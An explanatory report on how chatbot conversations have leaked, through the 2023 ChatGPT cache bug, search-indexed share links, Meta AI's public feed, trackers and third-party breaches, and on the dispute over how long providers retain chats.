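# Public leaks of chatbot conversations and the dispute over how long providers keep chats

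## What chatbot providers store, and the ChatGPT leak of March 2023

Chatbot providers, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Meta AI), keep records of what people write to their chatbots. Since 2023, strangers have been able to see some of those records. A software fault at OpenAI showed users the titles of other people's chats. Later, search engines listed pages that users had created to share a conversation, and Meta's app displayed chats in a public feed. These leaks feed a dispute over storage, in which critics argue that providers should keep fewer chats, delete them sooner and let fewer people read them. Providers answer that users published most of the leaked chats themselves, and that catching misuse requires storing some chats and letting some people read them.

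A consumer chatbot runs on the provider's servers, which store both sides of each conversation under the user's account. This is why a conversation begun on one device appears in the history list on another. The provider may train later models on stored conversations. Its staff or contractors may also read them, a practice called human review, to grade the model's answers or check for misuse. A misuse check can lead the provider to refer the user to the police. Retention is the length of time a provider keeps a conversation on its systems, including any time after the user deletes it.

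### What providers keep, and for how long

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, also read help pages and on-screen notices, because the details that matter most in practice are often there rather than in the policy. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, collected this material in February 2026 for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. All five trained on consumer chats by default and reserved a right for humans to read conversations. Only Gemini's interface warned users about this, telling them not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.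 Both studies rely on what the companies publish, and neither checked whether chats are deleted on time. The same caution applies to any retention period that a provider states.

ChatGPT keeps saved chats, including archived ones, until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini* page, but users can choose a shorter or longer period.

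How long Anthropic stores chats depends on whether the user agrees to their use for training, a choice the company began putting to consumer users in 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) set storage at five years for users who agree. For those who refuse, *How long do you store my data?* gave a limit of 30 days in the company's back-end systems as of October 2025. Christakis found the same two figures in February 2026 and objects that users who agree to help improve the model must also accept storage for about sixty times as long. Christakis recommends that retention not depend on the training choice.

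When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI and Anthropic remove it from the user's history at once and then have up to 30 days to delete it from their own systems. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* still gave that figure in July 2026. Christakis notes that deleting a chat also cuts short the five-year retention period that Claude users accept when they agree to training. OpenAI may keep a chat that it has already de-identified and detached from the account, and it keeps chats for longer where security or legal obligations require. Its help page sets no time limit for either exception. OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands* explains that a court order in The New York Times's lawsuit has already triggered the legal exception. A document saved to ChatGPT's Library remains after the user deletes the chat in which they uploaded it.

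All three companies also offer a chat that stays out of the history list, which OpenAI and Google call temporary and Anthropic calls incognito. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* allows the company to keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. An ordinary chat that the user deletes straight away usually has the same limit, so a temporary chat leaves the servers no sooner, but OpenAI does not train on it. Google's *Important updates in Gemini Apps* (2025) gave a period of 72 hours for temporary chats, partly so that Gemini can respond and partly for safety. Gemini users can also switch off Keep Activity, the setting that saves their history, but Google (2026) says it may still use human reviewers to protect the company, its users and the public. Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, even for users who have otherwise agreed to training.

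Google keeps Gemini chats longest when a human reviewer has read them. It stores reviewed chats separately, disconnected from the user's account, and keeps them for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals (Google, 2025). The policy tracker ConductAtlas recorded the same rule in *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* in May 2026. When a chat is flagged under Anthropic's usage policy, the company keeps the text for two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for seven. Those figures date from October 2025, and Christakis found the same seven-year period for safety scores in February 2026.

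Rating an answer can also make a provider keep a chat longer. When a Claude user gives an answer a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to the October 2025 version of its *Is my data used for model training?*. Christakis found at least two providers where rating an answer overrides the user's choice to opt out of training for that conversation, without telling the user.

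Anthropic has since set a minimum retention period for its Mythos-class models, which are among its most capable. Under a notice in force from 9 June 2026, it keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days for safety purposes on every platform that offers these models (Anthropic, 2026).

### The leak of 20 March 2023

On Monday 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users were seeing titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI published a technical account later that week.

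ChatGPT's servers did not look up every piece of user information in the main database. They kept copies in a cache, a faster store for data in frequent use, which ran on the open-source software Redis. To reach the cache, the servers drew on a shared pool of connections. A server would take a free connection, send a request, collect the answer and put the connection back for the next request. Answers came back in a queue, and only their place in the queue tied them to the requests. With two users, A and B, the fault ran like this:

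1. A opens ChatGPT. The server takes a connection from the pool and asks the cache for A's chat titles.
2. Something cancels A's request (say A closes the tab) after the question has gone out but before the server has collected the answer.
3. The cache answers anyway. A's titles now sit uncollected on the connection, which goes back into the pool.
4. B opens ChatGPT. The server happens to take the same connection, asks for B's titles and collects the answer already waiting there, which is A's.

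Most such cases caused a server error, and B had to try again. But sometimes the leftover data was the same type that B had requested, such as a list of titles. The software then accepted it as valid and showed A's titles to B.

The flaw was in redis-py, the open-source library OpenAI's servers used to connect to Redis, and it did harm only when a request was cancelled in that narrow gap. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. From then on, each connection had a small chance of returning someone else's data.

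Chat titles were the most visible part of the leak. OpenAI also said that the first message of a newly created conversation might have appeared in another person's history if both people were active at around the same time. It did not report that whole conversations were exposed. More seriously, the same bug may have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window: name, email address, payment address, card type, the last four digits of the card number and expiry date. The bug did not expose full card numbers.

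The 1.2% includes everyone whose details could have reached someone else, but OpenAI believed that extremely few people's details actually did. A stranger would have had to open a misdirected subscription email or visit ChatGPT's subscription page at the wrong moment. OpenAI could not rule out a few earlier cases, though it had confirmed none.

OpenAI wrote a patch for the library and worked with the Redis maintainers to release it. It also added a second check to its own systems, which compares cached data with the identity of the user requesting it. That check would have stopped step 4 even with the bug still in place. The company searched its logs to identify the people affected, notified them, and restored everyone's chat history except for a few hours' worth.

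### The regulators' response

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the leak in the press. On 30 March 2023 its president issued an emergency order that provisionally stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access there. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes grounds that went well beyond the bug. The authority suspected that OpenAI had not given people adequate notice, had no legal basis for training on their data, produced inaccurate statements about them and did not check users' ages.

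On 11 April the Garante suspended the order on nine conditions. Among other things, OpenAI had to explain its training, let people object to it, ask users their age and run a public information campaign. None of the conditions limited how long OpenAI could keep chats or who at the company could read them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age verification system.

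In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign across Italian media. Only one of the violations, the failure to notify the Garante, concerned the leak. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a company must report a risky breach to the competent authority within 72 hours. OpenAI had reported the leak to the Irish regulator on 23 March, assuming that Ireland would pass the information on, and had written directly to 440 people in Italy. The Garante held that OpenAI also had to report to Italy, because it had no establishment in the EU at the time and so no single national authority was in charge of it. The other violations concerned training, transparency, age checks and the 2023 information campaign. According to ThePrint, OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian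 revenue in the relevant period.

On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine and the rest of the decision on jurisdictional grounds, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). For cross-border matters, a company with an establishment in the EU answers to the authority of the country where that establishment is located. Ireland formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Garante's case was still open, and the court held that the case should have gone to Ireland at once.

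The Garante had argued that it kept jurisdiction over violations completed before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for that distinction and pointed out that applying it would require an authority to decide the merits of a case before knowing whether it had jurisdiction.

In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. The Cross-Border Data Forum noted just after the judgment that the Garante might still appeal, and that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. The leak quickly led to changes in ChatGPT, but three years later no European ruling on it remained in force.

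### Three ways a chat gets out

The March 2023 leak happened because the provider's system failed. A chat can also get out because the user publishes it, for instance by creating a share link, a web address where anyone who has it can read a copy. Search engines may list these links. Someone with legal power can also demand chats. A court, for example, can order a provider to preserve conversations it would otherwise delete, and then to hand some of them over.

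Each route of exposure needs its own defence. The check that OpenAI added to its cache protects against a system fault, but not against a user misunderstanding a share button. Shorter retention leaves a provider with less data to hand over to a court or expose through a fault, but it does not remove copies that strangers have already made of a page.

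## How shared chats became public in 2025 and 2026

In the exposures of 2025 and 2026, users pressed a share button, often to show a conversation to a friend or colleague, and created a copy that was open to everyone. These exposures did not require a software fault like the one in March 2023.

### How a share link ends up in a search engine

When a Claude user picks the sharing option "Anyone with a link", Anthropic copies the conversation to a page with its own web address. The copy includes every message sent up to that point (Cybernews, 2026), so a user who wants to show a colleague the last answer also shares everything they typed before it. It also includes any artifacts, Anthropic's name for documents and small apps made with Claude. ChatGPT and Grok have similar share links. A link does not give access to the rest of the user's account, but the page has no password, and strangers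 can't open it only because its address is hard to guess.

Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* describes the two usual ways a search engine gets the address of a shared chat. The site's owner can submit it, for example in a sitemap, which is a list of the site's pages. Or the search engine's crawler, a program that reads web pages and follows their links, can find the address on another page. The search engine may then index the chat, which means listing it so that it can appear in results. Once shared chats are indexed, strangers can find them in bulk, because Google and Bing let users limit a search to the part of a website where a provider keeps them.

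Site owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages not to open, and a noindex instruction on a page to tell search engines not to list it. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, a guide for site owners, the instruction can go in the page's code or in the header, the technical information a server sends with the page. Google then drops the page from its results even if other sites link to it, but its crawler has to open the page to find the instruction.

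In September 2023, shared conversations from Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, appeared in Google's search results. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2023), the share pages lacked a correctly set noindex instruction, which he considered a mistake and not a design decision.

### Meta AI's public feed, June 2025

Strangers could read Meta AI chats without a search engine. Meta launched the app in late April 2025 with a Discover tab, a feed of users' conversations that anyone with the app could browse. In June, X user Justine Moore shared posts from the feed that contained confessions of affairs, medical questions, legal dilemmas and tax records. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) describes similar posts, which its reporter saw within minutes of signing up. CPO Magazine's *Meta AI Adds Warning That All Prompts,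 Including Those With Personal Information* mentions audio recordings in which some speakers seemed to be minors, and material for a court case that named the participants. Some posts led to their author's profile and picture.

Android Authority reports that users published a chat to Meta's feed by pressing Share and then completing a second step, with a small disclaimer during the process. Many users seem to have thought that Share saved the chat privately, it says. CPO Magazine reports instead that Meta took chats for the feed from everyone who had not opted out. The two-step process makes that unlikely. Chats probably stayed private until users posted them, and many users probably did not realise they were posting.

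Meta responded by adding a warning that prompts could become public. Users saw it after pressing Share and had to press "Post to feed" to continue. CPO Magazine reported that by then the feed mostly showed posts from official Meta accounts.

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wanted more than that. By 3 July more than 10,000 people had signed its petition, Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), which asked the company to:

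- mark public posts with clear visual signs;
- explain sharing in better text, both when a user shares and wherever the post appears;
- use familiar conventions, such as the phone's standard share menu;
- notify people who had already posted chats, and tell them how to delete those posts permanently.

Mozilla said that Meta had contacted it and briefly made the warning screen mandatory. The petition asked Meta to make the change permanent.

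Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, reproduced the Meta dialog as it looked on 3 August. One option posted the chat to the public feed "so anyone can see it and engage", and the other created a link for "specific people". Willison found this wording clear, but noted that Meta might have rewritten it recently. The August dialog is therefore weak evidence of what users saw in June. Press reports gave examples from the feed but no count of how many people had posted by mistake.

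### ChatGPT's "discoverable" box, July 2025

OpenAI asked users more explicitly whether to make a chat searchable. Someone who shared a ChatGPT conversation saw a window titled "Public link created", with a box below labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Smaller text under the label said that this allowed the chat "to be shown in web searches". The box was empty by default, and a shared chat could appear in Google only if the user ticked it.

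In July 2025 Fast Company reported that such chats were appearing in Google searches. One user had written in detail about their sex life, their unhappiness in a foreign country and the post-traumatic stress disorder they believed they had. The chats did not carry users' names, but several contained enough detail to help identify who wrote them, according to *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025).

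OpenAI at first defended the label as "sufficiently clear" but removed the option within days. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called the option "a short-lived experiment" to help people find useful conversations, and said it had created too many opportunities for accidental sharing. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* reported that Google put the responsibility on OpenAI.

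Willison thought the confusion understandable, though some commentators could not see how anyone had misread such a plain option. He argued that "discoverable" is jargon. The line beneath it makes sense only to someone who knows that a web page can be public yet hard to find, and that "web searches" means Google and not a search box inside ChatGPT. Many people also click through any dialog that is in their way. He added that hardly anyone who shares a chat wants it in Google, so a sensible user could conclude that the box must mean something else.

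The figures reported for the size of the exposure measure different things. Fast Company's figure of about 4,500 came from a single site search, as Dataconomy explained. An anonymous researcher then collected indexed chats in bulk and ended up with nearly 100,000. 404 Media examined that collection in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* and found alleged non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts and relationship problems, and many requests for LinkedIn posts.

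The third figure, more than 130,000, covers chats with several chatbots, including Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. A researcher found them on the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. This figure is not an updated count of the ChatGPT chats on Google, and adding it to the 100,000 could count some chats twice.

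OpenAI also worked to have the chats removed from search engines, but this could not remove the copies stored on the Internet Archive's own servers. When Google removes a result, it deletes an entry from its own index. The page stays online until the site's owner takes it down, and other search engines may still list it, as MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* noted. Copies already saved by an archive or by the researcher remain even after the owner takes the page down.

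### Grok's share button, August 2025

While OpenAI faced criticism for its tick box, Grok's account on X claimed that Grok had no such sharing feature. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, replied "Grok ftw" (for the win). About three weeks later, Martin (2025) reported in the Forbes article *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats. The figure is an estimate that Google displays with its search results.

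Pressing Grok's share button created a link to a page that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo could index. xAI did not warn users about this or ask them to tick a box first. The indexed chats included questions about medicine and psychology, personal details and at least one password. Some contained instructions for making drugs and bombs. Visitors could also open images, spreadsheets and some text documents that users had uploaded.

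Martin contacted people whose chats were in the results. Andrew Clifford, a British journalist who had used Grok to summarise newspaper front pages, had not known that sharing the chats would make them searchable, but he did not mind much because they contained nothing sensitive. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had shared a summary of his blog posts with his team and was surprised to learn that it was on Google. It is hard to blame the problem on careless users when a professional AI researcher also misunderstood the share button.

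X users had been warning since January 2025 that Google was indexing Grok chats, so the pages had been exposed for at least seven months when Forbes reported on them. Nolan (2025) covered the story for Fortune two days later in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*. xAI did not respond to Forbes and did not immediately respond to Fortune. Nolan also cited a Business Insider report that Meta still allowed search engines to index shared Meta AI chats.

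### Claude, September 2025 and July 2026

Anthropic, unlike xAI, had tried to keep search engines away from shared chats. Some ended up in the results anyway, twice.

Martin (2025), in *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search*, reported the first episode on 8 September 2025. Google estimated that it had indexed just under 600 Claude conversations. Some contained the names and email addresses of company staff. Anthropic kept uploaded files private, but anyone could read the passages Claude had quoted from them in some chats. Users had received no warning that a shared chat could appear in a search engine. Anthropic said it blocked search engines' crawlers and that the chats were visible only because users had posted the links online. One user whom Martin identified from a chat denied posting it anywhere. Both statements can be true, since anyone who receives a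 link can post it. The results disappeared from Google that same day.

On the last weekend of July 2026, Reddit users noticed that a site search on Google again brought up a long list of Claude chats. *Think before you link* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites reports of more than 200 conversations over at least 25 pages of results and says the total number of affected users is unknown. WIRED found that Bing still showed "about 612 results" after the chats had gone from Google. These numbers do not show that more chats leaked than in 2025, but the 2026 episode was broader because it also exposed artifacts. *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (Schneier, 2026) says these included what looked like an AI therapy app and a dashboard for medical billing data. TechCrunch reported finding files with the names and phone numbers of primary school children.

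#### Why blocking the crawlers did not work

On 27 July, the Monday after that weekend, a reporter checked what Anthropic's servers sent to visitors and search engines. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* describes the result. Anthropic's robots.txt file told all crawlers not to open shared chats. The same pages also carried a noindex instruction in their header. Each measure sounds protective, but together they fail:

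1. A user creates a share link, and someone posts it on a public forum.
2. Google's crawler reads the forum and notes the address.
3. The crawler checks Anthropic's robots.txt file, sees that it may not open the page, and stays away.
4. The noindex instruction is in the header, which the crawler would receive only by requesting the page. Google therefore never sees it.
5. Google can still list the address, because it learned of it from the forum. A person who clicks on the result sees the whole chat, since robots.txt applies only to crawlers.

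To keep the pages out of Google, Anthropic would have had to let the crawler in so that it could read the noindex instruction and drop them. Noindex works only if search engines cooperate, and people who already have the link can still open the page. Mishcon de Reya points out that noindex is no substitute for making visitors log in.

WIRED's findings seem to conflict with Search Engine Journal's, because WIRED found no noindex tag in a sample of the exposed pages. A likely explanation is that WIRED looked for the tag in the pages' code while Search Engine Journal found the instruction in the header, but neither outlet says so. Search Engine Journal could not establish whether the header was there before the weekend, or what Google received when it first found the addresses. This uncertainty matters little for the chats, because a crawler that obeyed the robots.txt block could not have read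 any noindex instruction while the block was in place. An archived copy that WIRED consulted shows that the block dates back to at least September 2025.

Anthropic publishes artifacts in a separate part of its site that its robots.txt file did not cover. Search Engine Journal did not check whether those pages carried a noindex instruction. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* reported that Google searches on the Monday afternoon still turned up artifacts but no chats. Mishcon de Reya still found artifacts on Google on 19 August.

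#### What Anthropic and Google said

Anthropic told several outlets that it gives users control over sharing and does not send search engines lists of shared chats. It said the links "are not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". It added that a shared conversation is public and that third parties may archive it. The company also said that a link sent in a private message will not end up in a search engine. Google replied that site owners decide whether search engines may crawl and index their pages, and that Google always respects their instructions.

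Both replies are accurate but incomplete. Someone probably did post many of the links, and Google's documentation does warn site owners about combining the two instructions. But Anthropic did not mention the conflict between its own settings, a year after the same thing had happened with Claude chats. Pixel Envy notes that WIRED's article left open whether the addresses reached the search engines through users' posts or through something Anthropic did. Anthropic says it was users' posts, but Martin's 2025 interview with a user gives some reason for caution about that explanation.

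It is also unclear what Anthropic changed. The chats disappeared from Google, but Belfiore (2026) observes in *Anthropic assume l'indexation de vos conversations Claude par Google* that the company described no technical fix and said only that the system was working as intended. Nolan (2026) found in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* that many of the links still worked for anyone who had them. Users can switch off a link in Claude's privacy settings, but they have to unpublish artifacts separately, and only Anthropic can ask Google to remove a page from its results.

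### What the users had agreed to

In all four cases the user took a step that made the chat readable to others, and nobody had to break into anything. That supports the providers' claim that users published these chats, but how much the users agreed to varies widely.

ChatGPT users came closest to agreeing to make their chats public, because they ticked a box that mentioned web searches. Meta AI users posted to a feed that Meta had built to be public, although the app's design evidently misled many of them about who could see their posts. Grok users agreed only to create a link, and xAI opened the page to search engines without telling them. Claude users also agreed only to create a link. The phrase "anyone with a link" was accurate, but a reasonable person could take it to mean only the people they sent the link to. Anthropic at least meant to keep the pages out of search engines, and users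 may have had little control over where recipients posted the link.

The published counts are of web pages, and one person can create many, so they can't be used to work out how many people made chats public by mistake. Some people wanted their chats to be public. Martin found marketers discussing how to share Grok chats to promote businesses in Google's results. Other pages contained nothing that anyone would want to hide, such as the Claude chats, indexed by Google in 2025, in which Anthropic's own team had asked for a "comedy Anthropic office simulator".

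## The case against long retention and broad review

A chat can get out even if its author never shares it, because the provider keeps a copy. Critics of storage build their case on that copy:

1. People tell chatbots things they would tell few other people.
2. Some of what a provider stores will get out sooner or later, through a fault, a theft or a legal demand.
3. No privacy policy can prevent this, since software fails whatever the policy says and a court can override it.
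4. Providers should therefore store fewer chats, delete them sooner and let fewer people read them.

### Who argues what

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, is mainly concerned with legal demands for chat logs. It compares the logs to a handwritten diary and gives "how to escape an abusive relationship" as an example of what people type. Its argument, which doesn't depend on the leaks, is that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, the police and private litigants will eventually demand it. EFF wants companies to minimise the data that police can reach and to promise that they will fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying with a demand, and regularly publish how many they receive. It also calls for privacy laws that would limit what companies collect, use, retain and disclose.

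Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to search users' prompts to identify an unknown person. Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law centre, asked how far back OpenAI can run such a search. That depends on how long OpenAI keeps chats, because it cannot hand over those it has deleted.

In the second part of the study, published in June 2026, Christakis describes four ways a stored chat can leave the user's control. The provider can report it to the police, a government can demand it, an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain it, or a breach can expose it. A single stored chat is subject to all four risks, and useful features such as memory and connected tools make the record longer and more revealing.

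Christakis also cites the leaks, including those from sharing features, open databases and trackers. Breach notification laws require a company to report a leak after it happens. Christakis considers these laws necessary but argues that they do not settle how much sensitive data the company should have kept.

Ryan Kriger, a former privacy attorney at the US Federal Trade Commission, bases the same demand on data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for," he said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025).

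Many people who criticised the leaks objected to how chats become public, so their criticisms should not be counted as support for shorter retention. Mozilla's petition targeted Meta's public feed, and Willison complained about the wording of a ChatGPT dialog. The security website SafetyDetectives, which analysed leaked ChatGPT conversations, treated the leak as an interface flaw, according to Information Security Buzz.

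SafetyDetectives' analysis supports the claim that people confide in chatbots. It covered more than 43 million words and found people using ChatGPT as a therapist or a legal consultant. Nearly 60% of the conversations it flagged were "professional consultations". But people had chosen to share these chats, so they are weak evidence of how often people confide in chatbots in chats that stay private.

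The demand that fewer people read chats has less support than the demand that providers store fewer. EFF's three promises cover outsiders who want data, not a provider's own staff. Christakis objects to how providers decide whether to refer a user to the police. Automated classifiers flag alarming chats and escalate some to human reviewers, but the public can learn almost nothing about the criteria, the number of referrals or the error rate. That is a good argument for outside scrutiny of review, but it does not show that reviewers leak chats, and they played no part in the 2023 fault, the share links or Meta's feed.

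### Leaks in which nobody pressed share

Providers can answer much of the criticism over share links by pointing out that users created the links, but that defense does not apply to several other leaks.

#### ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console

Google Search Console shows website owners which search phrases brought up their pages. From September 2025, some owners found strange entries, a few more than 300 characters long. They read like messages from people asking a chatbot for help with a relationship or a business problem. Jason Packer, who owns the analytics consultancy Quantable, investigated about 200 of these entries. Slashdot's *Did ChatGPT Conversations Leak... Into Google Search Console Results?* quotes Ars Technica's account of what he found.

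According to Packer, ChatGPT looked up some answers on Google and used the user's prompt as the search phrase. Google then displayed that phrase to the owners of the sites in the results. Packer said that "nobody clicked share". The entries included a user's name only if the prompt did, but there seemed to be no way to remove them.

OpenAI said that only a small number of queries had leaked but would not give a figure. Packer suspected that every prompt that led to a Google search had been at risk for about two months. The number of leaked queries can't be worked out from the 200 entries, because each site owner sees only the searches that brought up their own site.

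The leak shows that a private chat can reach strangers without any action by the user. But it is a poor argument for shorter retention because, according to Packer, the prompt left OpenAI while ChatGPT was still generating the answer.

#### Chats stored by other companies

The exposure at 302.ai fits the critics' case much better. The company is an intermediary that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and other models. In October 2026, Cybernews researchers reported that anyone could open one of its cloud storage areas, which held 17.6 million files. Most of the 22.72 terabytes was images, video and audio, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026).

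The files included more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, answers and timestamps. Some contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. More than 26,000 ZIP archives held more conversation data, including attached files. Cybernews also found logs from a sex doll manufacturer's customer support chatbot, whose users may never have heard of 302.ai. The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything.

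In this case the chats were stored, so a shorter retention limit could have left fewer to find. How many fewer depends on how old the logs were. 302.ai would have had to set the limit itself, because the retention periods that OpenAI and Anthropic set for their own servers do not apply to copies held by an intermediary.

In November 2026 a similar weakness affected users of Notion AI, the assistant in the note-taking app Notion. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed a breach that exposed customer data and some Notion AI chats. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that this was Fireworks AI's second security incident.

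#### Trackers on chatbot websites

Many websites embed trackers, which are scripts from companies such as Google and Meta that measure visits and help target advertising. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues at Stony Brook University tested what trackers collect on 42 chatbot sites, 25 of them general chatbots and 17 specialised in health, law or education (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026).

The researchers created accounts and typed set prompts into two separate chats on each site. On most general sites, they asked about the weather in a city and then for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. They switched back and forth between the chats and recorded everything the browser sent out. They counted a leak when a request to an outside tracker contained the prompt or the chatbot's title for the conversation. To find out which user action triggered a leak, they ran a second experiment with a browser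 that logs what each script does.

The researchers found that 21 of the 42 sites sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent users' exact prompts. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek were among the sites that sent titles. Claude, Gemini and Meta AI were not, but the researchers did not count data that a site sent to its own parent company, so anything Gemini sent to Google would not appear in the results. On 15 of the 21 sites, the same outside company received the conversation's title or text along with the user's email address, which some sites scrambled before sending.

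The cause is ordinary web tracking. Trackers routinely read a web page's title, which on a shopping site might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot site often uses the conversation's title, which summarises what the user asked, as the page title. You.com put the entire prompt in the page's web address, where Google's advertising scripts collected it.

The test ran for two weeks in May 2026 from one location in the eastern United States. The researchers used free accounts on websites, not mobile apps, and accepted all tracking, so the results may not hold for people in Europe or people who refuse consent. The results are also partly out of date, since ChatGPT and Grok have removed the trackers in question and the legal chatbot TheLawGPT fixed its settings after the researchers contacted it.

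Shorter retention would do little about any of this. In the second experiment, six of the nine general sites leaked as soon as the user submitted a prompt. Even a provider that deleted every chat the same evening would be too late, and it could not delete the tracker company's copy.

Early deletion would still prevent some of these leaks, because users cannot reopen a deleted chat. All nine sites leaked the title when the user reopened an old chat, and three of them (QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn) leaked only then. Bekos and colleagues recommend making titles less revealing and using measurement tools that ignore what users write, and they note that blocking the scripts would also work. They do not ask for shorter retention.

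### How storage time changes the size of a breach

Retention matters most when an intruder or a fault exposes everything a provider has stored. Suppose a provider receives one million chats a day and its users never delete any. If it keeps each chat for 30 days, it holds 30 million at any time. If it keeps each one for five years, or 1,825 days, it holds about 1.8 billion, and a breach of the whole store exposes about 61 times as many chats.

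Anthropic keeps Claude users' chats for five years if they agree to training and for 30 days if they don't. Five years is about 61 times as long as 30 days, but a real provider's five-year store would be less than 61 times as large as its 30-day store, because people delete chats and because chatbot use has grown, which makes old chats a smaller share of the total. If the number of new chats doubled every year, the five-year store would be about 17 times as large.

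A breach of five years of stored chats would expose far more chats than a breach of one month's. The number of people affected would rise by much less, since someone who uses a chatbot every week would appear in both sets, but that person would have five years of chats exposed instead of one month. This comparison does not account for how likely a breach is.

### When a court overrides deletion

The critics' main evidence that providers can fail to keep a promise to delete chats comes from the copyright lawsuit The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. Other news organisations and book authors have related claims in the same proceedings. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to look for cases where the chatbot had reproduced their work.

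#### The preservation order

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs. She asked instead whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. After the news organisations renewed their request, Wang (2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to preserve and store separately all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

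The preservation order also covered temporary chats. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections and pointed out that the company's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. So OpenAI had not strictly broken its agreement with users, but someone who deleted a chat would hardly have expected the company to keep it.

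EFF publicly objected to the order. Noble (2025) argued in *Copyright Cases Should Not Threaten Chatbot Users’ Privacy* that it went far beyond what the case needed and took away a right to delete that the European Union and nineteen US states protect. The order ended later in 2025. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes its end as restoring users' control over their chats.

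The episode also shows a weakness in the short retention periods that critics propose. They reduce what a company holds when a lawsuit begins, but a preservation order can then suspend scheduled deletion, and new chats accumulate.

#### The 20 million chats

Alongside the dispute over deletion ran another over how many stored chats OpenAI had to hand over. The figures in circulation refer to different stages of it:

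| Date | Chats | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.4 billion | The news organisations proposed a sample of this size |
| July 2025 | 120 million | They asked the court to order a smaller sample |
| November 2025 | 20 million | Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole of an agreed sample |
| March 2026 | 88 million | Wang ordered OpenAI to produce these as well |

OpenAI (2025) argued in a court brief against the November order that a chat remains private after the company removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, because it may still describe someone's finances or immigration status. The users were not involved in the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI offered to search for relevant chats instead. It cited the news organisations' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the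 20 million.

Wang did not accept that chats reproducing no news articles were irrelevant, since they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections he relied on: the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the chats. OpenAI says it has complied.

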